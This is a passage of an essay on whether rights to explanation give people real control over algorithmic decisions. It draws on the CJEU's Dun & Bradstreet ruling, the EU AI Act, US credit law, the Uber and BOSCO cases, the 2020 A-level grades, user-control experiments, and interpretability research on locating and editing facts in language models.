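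The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what CK was entitled to. In February 2025, the Court of Justice answered that she had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. It held that the main purpose of this right is to let people use their rights under Article 22(3). It reasoned that people who can't understand the reasons for a decision before they contest it don't get the full protection of those rights. The court therefore treated understanding as necessary for control, but didn't suggest that it would be enough.

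Sending someone a complex formula, such as an algorithm, or a detailed description of every step doesn't satisfy Article 15(1)(h), because the court thought neither was concise and intelligible enough to be an explanation. A company can't excuse itself by saying that its system is too complicated. It must at least make clear which of the person's data it used. For a credit profile, the court suggested that it might be enough to give a counterfactual explanation, which tells the person how much the result would have changed with different data.

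The loan applicant could probably get a counterfactual under this ruling, but one about her income wouldn't reveal a repaid debt in her file. The court also pointed to another part of Article 15, which entitles people to the data an organisation holds about them. She can use that right to find the debt.

The court also limited companies' use of trade secrets to withhold explanations. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal its secrets, or other people's data, has to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. An official may therefore see a formula that is withheld from the person. An Austrian law normally denied people access whenever it would compromise a business secret, but the court held that EU law doesn't allow such a general rule.

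CK won on most of what mattered to her, but more than five years after an Austrian court had first agreed with her. The case then returned to Vienna. Even if she gets everything she asked for there, she will receive an explanation rather than a phone contract. To reverse the refusal, she would have to persuade the phone company or show that the assessment was wrong.

### A right that may only pacify

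Metikoš calls the right to an explanation, as the court now interprets it, a "procedural sedative". He fears that explanations will calm people without helping them contest anything. Companies write the explanations themselves and would rather not be held responsible for their mistakes. If they don't have to provide technical information, outsiders can hardly check what they say. When they claim a trade secret, the question goes to an overworked authority, and the company gains time.

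He also points out that different explanations of the same complicated model can contradict each other, so a company could choose the one it likes best. He concludes that people have a right to an explanation but not to an accurate one.

This conclusion goes somewhat too far. The Court of Justice requires an explanation of the procedure a company *actually* applied, and told Dun & Bradstreet to explain why its real assessment differed from the result it had given CK. A false explanation therefore breaks the law. The court held that a complex formula isn't enough by itself, but it didn't forbid companies to send one along with an explanation.

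But Metikoš is right that false explanations are hard to catch. CK noticed a problem because the company had told her that her credit was very good. If the company had invented a plausible reason for a low score, she might have believed it. The expert's list of other people's scores could have exposed the lie, but it contains their personal data, so a court or authority may decide to keep it from her.

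The evidence that explanations pacify people is indirect. Metikoš cites research on procedural justice, which has found that people value a fair procedure and a chance to take part even when they can't influence the outcome. That makes his worry plausible, but CK wasn't pacified, and the research doesn't show how people react to the letters companies send under the GDPR.

Metikoš would rather have organisations use simple models for important decisions, because people can explain those reliably. In *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making*, Douglas (2025) argues that the law should limit fully automated decisions to such models, because approximate explanations of complex models are too unreliable for people to use to overturn unfair decisions. Simple models would prevent many misleading explanations, but the imaginary lender already uses a very simple model, and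 that doesn't change the applicant's score of 70 points.

### Who can use an individual right

Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale argue in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017) that most people lack the time, money or expertise to use an individual right to an explanation, so the right would not help them even if every explanation were accurate. To use it, someone has to suspect that a computer has treated her unfairly, know that she can ask for an explanation, write to the right organisation, understand the answer and keep going if the organisation ignores her. This is hardest for people already in difficulty, such as someone with two jobs who has just lost her housing benefit.

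Suppose a faulty rule makes a lender wrongly refuse loans to 1,000 people. If 100 of them ask for an explanation, 40 of those recognise the fault and 10 pursue a complaint to the end, the lender may correct those 10 decisions and leave the other 990 unchanged. The 10 are likely to be better educated and have more free time than the rest. If a regulator made the lender change the rule and review its old decisions, all 1,000 people would benefit, including those who never knew anything was wrong.

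Edwards and Veale therefore put more hope in duties that don't depend on a complaint. For example, the GDPR requires organisations to assess the risks of certain systems before using them, and provides for certification by outside bodies.

This is a strong argument against relying on individual rights alone, but those rights are still useful. BEUC, which represents European consumer organisations, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people can't challenge wrong or discriminatory decisions if they don't know why an organisation made them. A regulator may also learn of a faulty rule only when someone who asked for an explanation reports it.

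### The AI Act's right to an explanation

The EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risk, added another right to an explanation. Under Article 86, people can ask an organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part an AI system played in a decision and the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The system's use must also be on the act's high-risk list, which includes assessing creditworthiness, choosing job applicants and deciding on public benefits.

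Article 86 covers some decisions that the GDPR's rules on automated decisions don't, because it also applies when an employee makes the decision based on a system's output. It is narrower in other ways. It applies only to the extent that other EU law doesn't already give people the same right, and AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms in society, published a commentary arguing that it may therefore have limited practical effect. It also gives people only a right to an explanation, so someone who wants the decision reviewed or reversed has to use another law.

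The starting date of the right in Article 86 is slightly uncertain. In July 2026, the EU postponed parts of the AI Act through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The amended act generally applies from 2 August 2026. According to Holistic AI's *Article 113*, which reproduces the new timetable, the rules in Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, apply to the listed high-risk uses only from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which isn't on the list of postponed chapters. The law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* that dates the amendments don't specifically address stay the same. On the most natural reading, people have therefore had this right since 2 August 2026.

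However, the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk. A lender could argue that no system counts as high-risk until those rules apply, so nobody can use Article 86 before December 2027. An applicant could answer that the list of high-risk uses already exists and that legislators would have named Article 86 if they had meant to postpone it. The applicant's argument seems better, but a court may have to decide.

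### Credit notices in the United States

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing regulation have required American lenders that refuse someone credit to state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The official commentary on the regulation says that more than four reasons are unlikely to be helpful, and that the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. She might therefore read "amount of debt" and "length of residence" without learning that three more years at her address would be enough to get the credit.

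In 2022 and 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued two circulars about applying these rules to complex algorithms. The bureau said that a lender can't leave out the reasons because its model is too complicated, and can't pick the closest phrase from a standard form if the real reason was something else. It withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. The act and the regulation stayed in force and contain no exception for complex models, so lenders still owe applicants specific reasons, but applicants no longer have a clear official statement to quote to a lender.

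The right to correct mistakes comes from a different law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act. If a lender refuses an applicant based on a credit report, she can get a free copy and dispute any errors, and the agency that produced the report has to investigate. A corrected report doesn't oblige the lender to approve her, and she usually has to apply again.

Colorado passed an AI law in 2024 that would have combined these rights. People refused a loan, job or home would have got the principal reasons, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal, with a human reviewer where technically feasible. But the state postponed the law and then rewrote it before it took effect. The new version is due to start on 1 January 2027, so it has no results yet.

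| Law | Information | Power to act |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | An explanation of the procedure applied to the person's data | Human intervention and a right to contest, for decisions a computer makes alone |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the decision's main elements | None |
| US credit laws | The principal reasons for a refusal, and the credit report behind it | A right to dispute errors in the report |
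| Colorado's 2024 law, before the rewrite | The principal reasons for the decision | Correction of wrong data, and an appeal |

### The Uber and Ola drivers

Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola were among the first to use the GDPR against automated management. In 2020, drivers from Britain and elsewhere took the companies to court in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters. Their union, the App Drivers and Couriers Union, supported them, as did Worker Info Exchange, which helps workers get their data. Some of the drivers wanted to know how the companies allocated trips and calculated pay. Others had lost their accounts after Uber accused them of fraud, and said the company had never told them exactly what they were accused of doing.

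In March 2021, the Amsterdam District Court rejected many of the drivers' requests to Uber. It accepted that the dismissals weren't fully automated, because employees had investigated the alleged frauds. But it rejected Uber's argument that drivers were abusing their right of access if they also wanted the data for collective bargaining. It also found that Ola had used a fully automated process to deduct money from drivers' earnings, and ordered Ola to explain that process.

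The drivers did much better on appeal. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber's human review of several of the dismissals had been little more than symbolic. It ordered Uber to explain those dismissals and to tell drivers more about how it allocated trips and set fares. Uber didn't fully comply, and in October 2023 a court ordered it to pay 584,000 euros in penalties for failing to give two of the dismissed drivers the required information.

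The drivers' lawyers and organisations did most of the reading in these cases. They mainly established facts about the company's procedures, for example that an employee's name on a dismissal didn't mean anyone had seriously looked at it. No driver could have shown this from the message that closed his account. After three years of litigation, the drivers had won a right to be told why Uber had dismissed them, but the order to explain didn't give them their jobs back.

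Other drivers achieved more without an explanation of the algorithm's decisions. In February 2021, the Amsterdam District Court ordered Uber to reinstate six drivers and compensate them. It was a default judgment because Uber hadn't appeared in court, and the company said it would contest it. The same month, the UK Supreme Court ruled that Uber drivers were workers, not independent contractors. Two former drivers, James Farrar and Yaseen Aslam, had brought that case, and both later helped to lead the union. The judges relied on facts that any driver could observe, such as Uber setting the fares and penalising drivers who turned down too many trips. Uber then announced that its more than 70,000 British drivers would get holiday pay and at least the minimum wage, which changed their pay far more than anything they had learned about the algorithm.

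### Spain's electricity discount

The Spanish government uses a program called BOSCO to decide who is entitled to a discount on their electricity bill. Electricity companies enter an applicant's details, and the program checks them against official records. Civio, a non-profit newsroom in Madrid, had built an online tool to help people find out whether they qualified. It learned that some people who seemed to qualify were being refused, and asked the government for BOSCO's source code in 2018.

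The government refused, but Spain's transparency council decided in 2019 that Civio should get the technical specification and test results, though not the code. Civio's staff compared these documents with the law and found that the program turned down people who were entitled to the discount, including some who received widow's pensions.

They could find this without the code because they knew the right answers. The law sets out who should get the discount, so a reader can take a person who clearly qualifies and check whether the program's rules would give it to her. A loan applicant can't check her refusal this way, because no law requires a lender to approve someone with her income and debt.

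Civio kept asking for the code because the program might not do what its specification described. The government argued that disclosure would infringe its intellectual property and endanger security, and two lower courts agreed. In September 2025, the Supreme Court ordered the government to give Civio access to the code. The judges held that citizens need to be able to check the programs that public authorities use to decide on their rights.

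This was an important victory for anyone who wants to examine public software in Spain, but it took seven years. The judgment concerned access and didn't award the discount to anyone. A widow whom the program had wrongly refused would still have to get the decision corrected, or wait for the government to fix the program and review old applications. If she heard about Civio's findings, she could point to a known fault to support her case.

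### The exam grades of 2020

The British government changed its mind much faster about the grades it gave students in England in 2020. It had cancelled that summer's A-levels, which largely decide university places, because of the COVID-19 pandemic. Teachers instead estimated each student's grade and ranked the students in each subject. Ofqual, the exams regulator, expected teachers to be too generous, so it used a statistical model to set the final grades.

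For larger classes, the model calculated the school's grade distribution and then assigned grades in the order of the teachers' ranking. It based the distribution mainly on the school's results in the previous three years, adjusted for how well this year's students had done in earlier exams, and did not use the teachers' estimates.

Suppose a school has 20 chemistry students, and 10 per cent of its past students got an A, 30 per cent a B, 40 per cent a C and 20 per cent a D. If this year's students did about as well in earlier exams as the past students did, the model gives out 2 As, 6 Bs, 8 Cs and 4 Ds. The student her teachers rank third gets a B, even if they are certain she would have got an A. Even if she understood this completely, she could not improve her grade, because it depends on former students' results and a ranking her school has already submitted.

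When students got their grades on 13 August, nearly 40 per cent of the grades were lower than the teachers' estimates. On the same day, Ofqual published a technical report of more than 300 pages about the model. Statisticians, computer scientists and journalists read it and quickly found problems. The model couldn't work for very small classes, so students in classes of five or fewer received their teachers' estimates, which tended to be higher. Private schools have more of these classes, so their students benefited most. Critics also noticed that Ofqual had tested the model on the 2019 results using rankings based on students' actual marks. Teachers' rankings were bound to be less accurate, so the tests made the model look better than it was.

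Many students could see that something was wrong without the report, by comparing their grade with their teachers' estimate. Students protested in London, some with signs insulting the algorithm. Members of Parliament from the governing party complained, and lawyers prepared to challenge the grades in court. Scotland had already abandoned similar adjustments on 11 August. On 17 August, four days after the results, the government and Ofqual gave students their teachers' estimate or the model's grade, whichever was higher.

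The experts' criticism probably helped, because it showed that the problem affected more than a few unlucky students. But the government gave in before any court had ruled, and without anyone first winning a right to an explanation. Hundreds of thousands of families had received results on the same morning, and ministers needed their votes. By contrast, a lender's customers are refused on different days and mostly never meet.

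The reversal also left some universities with far more qualified applicants than places, because the share of A-level grades that were A or A* rose from about a quarter in 2019 to well over a third. The protesters were right that the model was unfair, but they didn't have to show that the teachers' estimates were accurate.

### The need for a critical audience

In *Transparent to whom?* (2019), Jakko Kemper and Daan Kolkman offer a partial explanation of these results. They argue that transparency makes a system accountable only if it has a critical and informed audience, meaning people who are able and willing to examine what an organisation discloses.

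One example is the 2050 Calculator, a British government model of energy use and emissions. Its developers made it open so that anyone could examine the details, but found that very few people looked at the documentation. They also felt that people became less inclined to dispute the model's results once it was open, so openness apparently made people trust the model even though hardly anyone had checked it. This evidence is only the developers' own impressions, so it doesn't establish how much the public's attitude changed.

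Experts don't always make a critical audience either. The US Congressional Budget Office reviewed Pensim2, a British model of future pensions. It was well qualified because it uses the same type of model, but Kemper and Kolkman think this also made it unlikely to ask whether that type of model was suitable at all. One of Pensim2's developers told an interviewer that he had no idea how some of its numbers had originally been worked out.

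The people who questioned BOSCO, the exam grades and the dismissals had more reason to look for errors than readers of the 2050 Calculator did, and were better able to recognise them. The drivers had lost their income, the students had lost university places, and Civio already had evidence that people were missing out on the discount. The drivers could also compare the system's decisions with what they had done at work, the students with their teachers' estimates, and Civio with the law. Nobody's bill depended on the 2050 Calculator, and an ordinary reader would have had little idea what its results should have been.

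But having a critical audience matters more for finding a fault than for getting it corrected. Civio had identified BOSCO's mistakes by 2019 but needed six more years to get the code. The students got new grades within four days, though few of them had read the technical report, because they could put more pressure on the people in charge.

Unions, journalists and courts can supply some of what an individual lacks. A union can pay for lawyers, and it can collect data from many members to check whether the company treats similar drivers alike. A newsroom can investigate a case for years and publish what it finds. A court can order a company to hand over information and fine it every day until it does. Someone who has only a journalist's help may get publicity without getting her money.

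Intermediaries also choose which cases to take. A union will prefer a dismissal that resembles many others, and a journalist a fault that affects thousands of people. An applicant whose credit file contains someone else's court record may have a stronger complaint, but she is unlikely to interest either. People who give up after the first letter also seldom appear in the news or in court, so the famous cases are a poor guide to what usually happens when people ask for an explanation.

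## Control without understanding, and the feeling of control without the fact

Few of the students who got new A-level grades after the 2020 protests had read Ofqual's report on its model. If people can change decisions they don't understand, that counts against Liu and Xu's claim that control requires understanding. But protest is a poor test of the claim, because nobody can count on it working a second time. Standing powers are a better test, such as the right to refuse to be judged by a program (an opt-out), to reject its result (a veto), or to have a human decide.

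### Powers that work without knowledge of the mechanism

Suppose the imaginary lender lets applicants ask for a loan officer's decision instead of the program's. Of 100 applicants, the program would approve 60 and refuse 40. Officers would approve 90 per cent of the people the program would approve, and 30 per cent of those it would refuse.

| When applicants ask for an officer | Loans approved |
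|---|---|
| Never | 60 |
| Always, before the program decides | 54 + 12 = 66 |
| Only after the program refuses them | 60 + 12 = 72 |

If everyone asks in advance, twelve people gain a loan and six lose one that the program would have given them. If applicants can wait for the program's answer before asking, nobody loses a loan by doing so. To make good use of this right, applicants need to know the program's decision but not the reasons for it.

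Still, a refused applicant who asks for an officer has only a 30 per cent chance of a loan. That is a benefit, but it isn't control in Chin and colleagues' sense, which requires reaching a goal reliably. A veto is more reliable. A patient who refuses a drug that a program recommends won't get it, however little he knows about the program. He controls whether he takes the drug, so control is possible without understanding the system.

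However, a veto can only stop an action. People can use one to refuse a treatment or training course they don't want, but a rejected loan applicant wants the lender to approve the loan, and no lender could let applicants veto their own rejections.

### Dividing snacks

*Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness* (Lee, Jain and colleagues, 2019) compared the effects of explaining a program's decision and letting people change it. Seventy-one people, in 23 groups of two to seven, used a program called Spliddit to divide snacks and drinks, which they kept. Each person spread points over the items according to how much they wanted them. The program was designed to maximize the product of everyone's point totals for the items they received.

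For example, suppose two people each have 1,000 points. One gives 500 to the chocolate, 400 to the crisps and 100 to the lemonade. The other gives them 300, 150 and 550 respectively. If the first person gets the chocolate and crisps and the second gets the lemonade, they have 900 and 550 points, and the product is 495,000. If the crisps go to the second person instead, they have 500 and 700 points. That is more equal, but the product is only 350,000, so the program selects the first division.

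Participants rated the fairness of the division three times on a seven-point scale. They gave the first rating after seeing the result and the second after the researchers explained the rule and showed a table of everyone's points. They could then try out other divisions, first alone and then as a group, before giving the third rating.

The description of the rule alone didn't persuade people that the result was fair. The table of points changed minds in both directions. One woman had wondered whether the other participant had left her so many items because she was a woman, and was reassured to see that they wanted only certain things. But some people who had been happy with their own share became less happy when they saw that others had far fewer points. A few also discovered they disagreed with the rule, because they cared more about equal shares than a large product.

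Once the groups could change the result, all of them considered the program's division fair, although only 22 per cent changed it. Seventeen participants said that trying other divisions had shown them there might be no better one. They learned something about the decision by being able to change it, whereas understanding usually comes before control.

This is limited evidence for control without understanding. Everyone had seen the explanation before they could change anything, so the experiment can't show what the power to make changes would have achieved alone. The groups also talked during the last stage, and many participants said the conversation made the result feel fairer. For instance, one woman mentioned that she wanted an item for her flight, which wasn't in any table of points, and another participant then thought she should obviously have it.

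The explanation also made some people less willing to use their power. Eleven participants found it hard to go against the program's numbers. In one group, one person wanted to give their only item to someone who valued it more, and the recipient was glad to accept. After a third member pointed out that the giver's total would fall sharply, the recipient became uncomfortable, and the group left the division as it was.

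### Forecasts that people could slightly change

In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford worried about openness without power. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, studied nearly the opposite, a little power with hardly any openness. They asked people to forecast American high school students' percentiles on a mathematics test, where a student at the 70th percentile had done better than about 70 per cent of the others. Participants earned more if their forecasts were accurate.

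Participants could rely on a statistical model instead of their own judgement. The researchers told them which nine facts about each student the model used, that thoughtful analysts had built it, and that its forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Nobody could have simulated the model from that description. Participants had to decide whether to use the model before they began, and the researchers randomly varied how much participants could change its forecasts if they chose it.

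| Changes allowed to the model's forecasts | Chose the model, first experiment (288 people) | Chose the model, second experiment (816 people) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 47% |
| Up to 2 percentiles | Not tested | 68% |
| Up to 5 percentiles | Not tested | 71% |
| Up to 10 percentiles | 76% | 71% |
| Any change, but to only 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% | Not tested |

People who could change the forecasts also made smaller errors on average than people who couldn't, because more of them used the model, which forecast much better than most participants did.

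A third experiment, with 818 people, looked at what happened after they had some experience. In the first round, the researchers assigned each person one of three methods: accepting the model's forecasts, changing them by up to 10 percentiles, or changing them freely. People who could make changes were more satisfied with their method, but those who could change the forecasts freely made larger errors than those who had to accept them.

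Everyone then learned how far off their forecasts had been and chose a method for a second round. Those who chose to change the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles were off by 17.9 percentiles on average, about the same as those who used the forecasts unchanged (18.2). The average error was 20.3 for people who chose unlimited changes and 24.5 for people who ignored the model. These figures partly reflect who chose each method, but the first-round result doesn't have that problem.

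### Using a power blindly

A defender of Liu and Xu could object that a power used blindly isn't control. Suppose the lender has two scoring models and lets each applicant choose between "Model A" and "Model B" without telling her anything about them. Her choice may well decide whether she gets the loan, but she might as well toss a coin, because nothing connects the choice to what she wants.

The objection is right about this applicant, but she doesn't need to know how the models work to choose well. A hotel guest who finds two unlabelled taps in the shower can't control the temperature until she has tried them and seen what each one does. She can then control it while still knowing nothing about the plumbing. Likewise, the applicant could choose well if the lender told her which model would approve her.

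Learning by trial requires quick results and mistakes that do little harm. The hotel guest risks a moment of cold water, but a mortgage applicant might wait weeks for each answer and lose the flat in the meantime. She needs another way to learn what a choice will do.

People who oversee a system for others face a harder version of this problem, because they must judge when it is wrong about somebody else. The forecasters with complete freedom to overrule the model were in a similar position. They couldn't reliably tell when to do so, and their changes made the forecasts worse. Dietvorst and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which people's adjustments also reduced accuracy. The forecasters weren't trained officials, and their task was artificial, so the result doesn't show how often a caseworker's corrections do harm.

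Dietvorst and colleagues note, however, that large changes can improve a forecast if the person has important information that the model lacks. In this experiment the participants saw the same nine facts as the model, so they had little to add. An official who reads only the file the program used is in much the same position, but one who talks to the applicant may learn something the file omits, such as eight years of rent receipts.

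Showing overseers the inside of the model might not help. In most of the experiments on New York apartments, people who saw the model's weights were less likely to correct an absurd price. An overseer can often recognise a wrong decision from the facts of the case, without tracing the calculation.

One way to deal with poor overseers is to limit their power, as Dietvorst and colleagues did with their 10-percentile cap. That may improve the average decision, but it can be bad for the person with the strongest complaint. Suppose a loan officer may add at most 10 points to an applicant's score. In the earlier case of the repaid debt, the officer would believe the applicant's proof but could only raise her score from 70 to 80, when it should be 100, and she still wouldn't get the loan. An officer who could correct the record without limit, but needed a good reason to change anything else, would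 serve her better.

Control therefore seems to need some knowledge, but less than Liu and Xu require. The person has to know that she has the power, what will probably happen if she uses it and if she doesn't, and which result she prefers. The more her power works through the model, the more somebody also has to understand the model. A patient deciding whether to refuse a drug needs to know what it will do to him, but he needs to know how the program came to recommend it only if that bears on whether the drug will suit him. Someone who wants to change a score by changing her finances needs to know how the score depends on them, or needs an adviser who knows.

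### Feeling in control

The forecasters valued even a very small amount of control. In the second experiment, people who could change each forecast by 2 percentiles could reduce the average error by at most 2, from about 17.5 to 15.5, and only by making the right change every time. Under the payment rule, that could earn them at most 10 cents more. Yet being allowed to make these changes raised the share of people who chose the model from 47 to 68 per cent, almost as much as being allowed to change forecasts by 10 percentiles did.

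This helped the forecasters, because the model predicted better than they did. But it also shows how little control an organisation might need to give people to win their acceptance. If the lender let every applicant add 2 points to her score, only those with 98 or 99 points would get a different decision. An applicant with 70 points would get the same decision with 72, but she might feel that the lender had given her a say.

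*Challenges in enabling user control over algorithm-based services* (König, 2022) cites research by Vaccaro and colleagues from 2018 as evidence that placebo controls, settings that have no effect, may make users more satisfied. People sometimes have good reason to like a setting they rarely use, so satisfaction alone doesn't show that they have been fooled. The groups that left Spliddit's division unchanged could have changed it if they had wanted to, whereas with a placebo it would have stayed the same whatever they did.

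Users can find it hard to tell whether they control a system or only feel that they do. A loan applicant could move a slider on the lender's form, keep everything else the same and see whether her score changes. A control on a video service is harder to test because the recommendations change from day to day anyway. Suppose cooking videos make up 20 of every 100 recommendations to a group of users, who all press a button to say they don't want them. A week later the number is 14, and the button seems to work. But if a similar group pressed a button connected to nothing, and their number fell from 20 to 15, the real button reduced the number by only one. A single user who sees the drop from 20 to 14 has no second group to compare it with.

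People's judgements of fairness are also a poor guide to how much control they have, because they depend on who wins. Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, told workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk that the site was trying out a program to decide who would earn a qualification that gives access to better-paid tasks. They described how developers had built the program and how often it was wrong about different demographic groups. Then they gave each worker a random "pass" or "fail". Workers who passed rated the program as fairer, and this effect was larger than the effect of learning whether the program was biased against some groups. The workers had no control over the result in either case. (The researchers told them afterwards that the program wasn't real.)

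Human involvement in a decision procedure affects how fair people think it is. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023), in *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, asked people to judge the fairness of procedures for making public decisions, such as school admissions, without telling them the outcome of any particular case. People thought the procedure was fairest when a human used a program's predictions but kept a high degree of control, and least fair when everything was left to the program. They considered a procedure in which the human usually just followed the program about as fair as one with no program.

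That last result is troubling for anyone who relies on a right to a human decision. If an official follows the program in 98 of 100 cases, the right may change very little for the person concerned, but the procedure may still seem fair to the public. The official may, however, follow the program because it is usually correct. To find out, one would have to check what the official does when the program is wrong.

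A feeling of control can also shift blame. Twelve of Lee and colleagues' participants blamed any unsatisfactory division on how people had assigned their points, not on the program. One said that if you feel the result is unfair, "that's your fault". This was partly true, since their points did affect the division, but somebody else had decided to multiply the points together. A loan applicant who moves a disconnected slider and is then refused might blame herself in the same way, though the slider had no effect on the decision.

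### Learning to conform

A true disclosure may strengthen the decision maker too. Hao Wang argued this in 2022 about the FICO credit score, which more than 90 per cent of American lenders use. FICO publishes what kinds of information it considers, so people know that paying their bills on time improves their score. They try to become the kind of customer the score treats as good. In Wang's view, they gradually come to see its standards as natural and necessary, and stop asking whether the system is arbitrary or unfair. Lenders benefit because these disciplined customers are less likely to default, and lenders can still charge them high interest. Wang concludes that transparency can be a form of manipulation when one side has much more power than the other.

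In *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation*, Klenk (2023) shares the worry but rejects Wang's argument for it, which relies on the idea that manipulators exploit people's weaknesses. Klenk objects that following norms, and even treating them as objective, is an ordinary human trait that often serves people well, and it would be odd to call it a weakness only in this case. People also lose something by accepting norms uncritically whether or not anyone has power over them. And exploiting a weakness isn't always manipulation. A manager who openly threatens an employee's career exploits her weak position, but this isn't manipulation on the account Wang borrows, which requires the influence to be hidden.

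Klenk's most important objection is that the credit system itself is unfair, with or without the disclosure. If publishing the criteria leads people to tolerate an unfair system, they miss a chance to end it, but they are no worse off than before. He adds that nobody has shown that secrecy would make people more likely to resist.

The second point is stronger than the first. Suppose that 50 people a year complain about the lender's rule on addresses, and the lender is close to dropping it. The lender then publishes a neat formula, people begin to see the rule as unchangeable, and complaints fall to 10, so the lender keeps the rule. Klenk would say that applicants have missed a benefit rather than suffered a harm. But if they would otherwise have been free of the rule by next year, that distinction won't matter much to them. Whether publication ever has this effect is an empirical question,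 and complaints might just as easily rise as more people learn of the rule.

Klenk proposes a different test, under which influence is manipulative if the person using it wants it to work but doesn't choose the method in order to show people reasons. For example, a company that explains its program in a video isn't being manipulative if it chose video because people learn well that way, but it is if it chose video to make itself look good. A company may also be manipulative if it publishes excellent information only to satisfy a regulator, but not if it honestly tries to inform people and doesn't succeed.

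This account plausibly explains what is wrong with some disclosures, but it concerns the company's motives, whereas a loan applicant's control depends on what she can do with the information. She can use a lender's formula to plan even if the lender published it purely for publicity, and she may organise her life around a rule she ought to oppose even if the lender had the best intentions. Conforming is not always a loss, though. Paying bills on time spares a borrower late fees as well as raising her score, so she can have good reasons of her own to follow that norm while still objecting to others.

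### Describing oneself to a recommender

People who use a recommender system, such as the software that selects posts or videos, might avoid this problem if they could decide how much weight it gives to popularity, how recent its suggestions are or how many political views it covers. They would then have a say in the system's rules as well as its results. König supports this aim but thinks it has a drawback, because users have to describe what they value in terms the system can process.

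One of his examples is an assistant that looks for meeting requests in emails. Suppose 20 of 100 emails contain a request. With one setting, the assistant misses 8 of them and wrongly flags 2 other emails. With another, it misses 2 and wrongly flags 8. Both settings are right about 90 emails, so the user can't choose between them by accuracy. She has to decide how many false alarms she would accept to avoid missing a meeting, or keep the default and accept the tradeoff somebody chose for it.

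Most people can answer this question for emails, but find it harder to say what percentage of their news should be cheerful or how much disagreement they want to read. König compares adjusting such a system to giving oneself a psychological test. Users try different values, see what feels right and learn to think of their preferences as quantities. As they gain control over their recommendations, the company running the service may record their answers and add them to what it already knows about them.

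König acknowledges that this can be good for people. He describes a project in which people helped design a program for distributing donated food. They had to say, for instance, whether a district's poverty should count twice as much as travel time. Some noticed they had been applying their own rules inconsistently, and said writing down numbers helped them reconcile conflicting beliefs. But König doubts that many users of a news feed would want to examine themselves like this, and some might use the settings to see only views they already hold.

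König's argument applies best to detailed controls over complicated preferences. A user who asks for fewer football videos hardly has to change how she thinks about herself. The worry about data also depends on what the company does with the settings, since it could keep them separate from its advertising profiles. König is also writing about people whom a system is supposed to serve, whereas a lender has its own interests to protect and would hardly let an applicant decide how much her debts count.

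Users who don't want to describe themselves in a recommender's terms could have a switch that turns the recommender off and shows posts in chronological order. They would need to know only what the switch does. But they couldn't use it to ask for more science and less football, because that requires a recommender and a way to tell it what they like.

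## Whether experts who see inside a neural network can correct it

Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, can often detect an error in the activations of a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, but they manage to correct it much less often. These researchers have the skill to read a model, full access to it and permission to change it. A refused loan applicant usually lacks all three, but the researchers' results suggest that gaining them would not be enough to reliably correct a model.

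### Reading, tracing, editing and steering

A language model turns text into numbers and processes them in a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every word or part of a word. Qwen 2.5 7B, a model with about seven billion weights from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 28 layers and 3,584 activations in each list. Researchers treat each list as a point in a 3,584-dimensional space. Moving in a given direction in this space raises some activations and lowers others in fixed proportions.

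Four techniques matter here:

- Probing reads information from activations. Researchers record the activations for texts they have labelled, such as true and false statements, and fit a formula that adds up the activations with weights, much like the loan formula. If the formula sorts new texts correctly, the activations contain the information.
- Causal tracing looks for the place where a piece of information matters. Researchers spoil the input so that the model no longer gives the right answer, then restore the original activations in one place and see how far the right answer comes back.
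- Editing permanently changes some of the model's weights.
- Steering leaves the weights alone and changes the activations while the model runs, usually by adding a multiple of some direction. A common choice is the average of the activations for texts with the wanted property, minus the average for texts without it.

Probing and tracing are ways of seeing what is in a model, while editing and steering are ways of controlling it.

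### Where a fact is and where to change it

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether knowing where a model stores a fact helps in changing it. They used GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, and 652 facts that it completed correctly.

They measured storage by causal tracing. In one example, a model had to complete a sentence about the city where the Space Needle stands, and gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. When the researchers added random noise to the numbers representing the tower's name, this fell to 0.001. Suppose that restoring the activations in a few layers brings it back to 0.462. The tracing effect is then

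(0.462 − 0.001) ÷ (0.923 − 0.001) = 0.5,

so those layers recover half of what the noise destroyed.

To change the facts, they used ROME, a method that edits the weights of one layer so that the model gives a new, false answer, such as that a university in Madrid is in Sweden. They scored each edit by the share of the possible increase in the new answer's probability that it achieved. An edit that raises the probability from 10 to 82 per cent scores 0.8, because it achieves 72 of a possible 90 percentage points. They tried nine layers for every fact and looked for what predicted a high score.

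| Basis for the prediction | Share of the variation in scores it explains |
|---|---|
| The layer they edited | 94.7% |
| The tracing effect at that layer | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Knowing where tracing located a fact barely helped in choosing where to edit. At layer 6, where people normally apply ROME to this model, edits worked slightly worse for facts with a larger tracing effect at that layer.

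These percentages somewhat exaggerate the contrast. ROME's average score was above 96 per cent at every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But they also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all the combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variation in editing success on average, and the tracing effect never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Tracing was most informative in an artificial task designed to resemble it, with the same noise in the input. Even in that task, always editing an early or middle layer worked better than using the tracing results to choose one.

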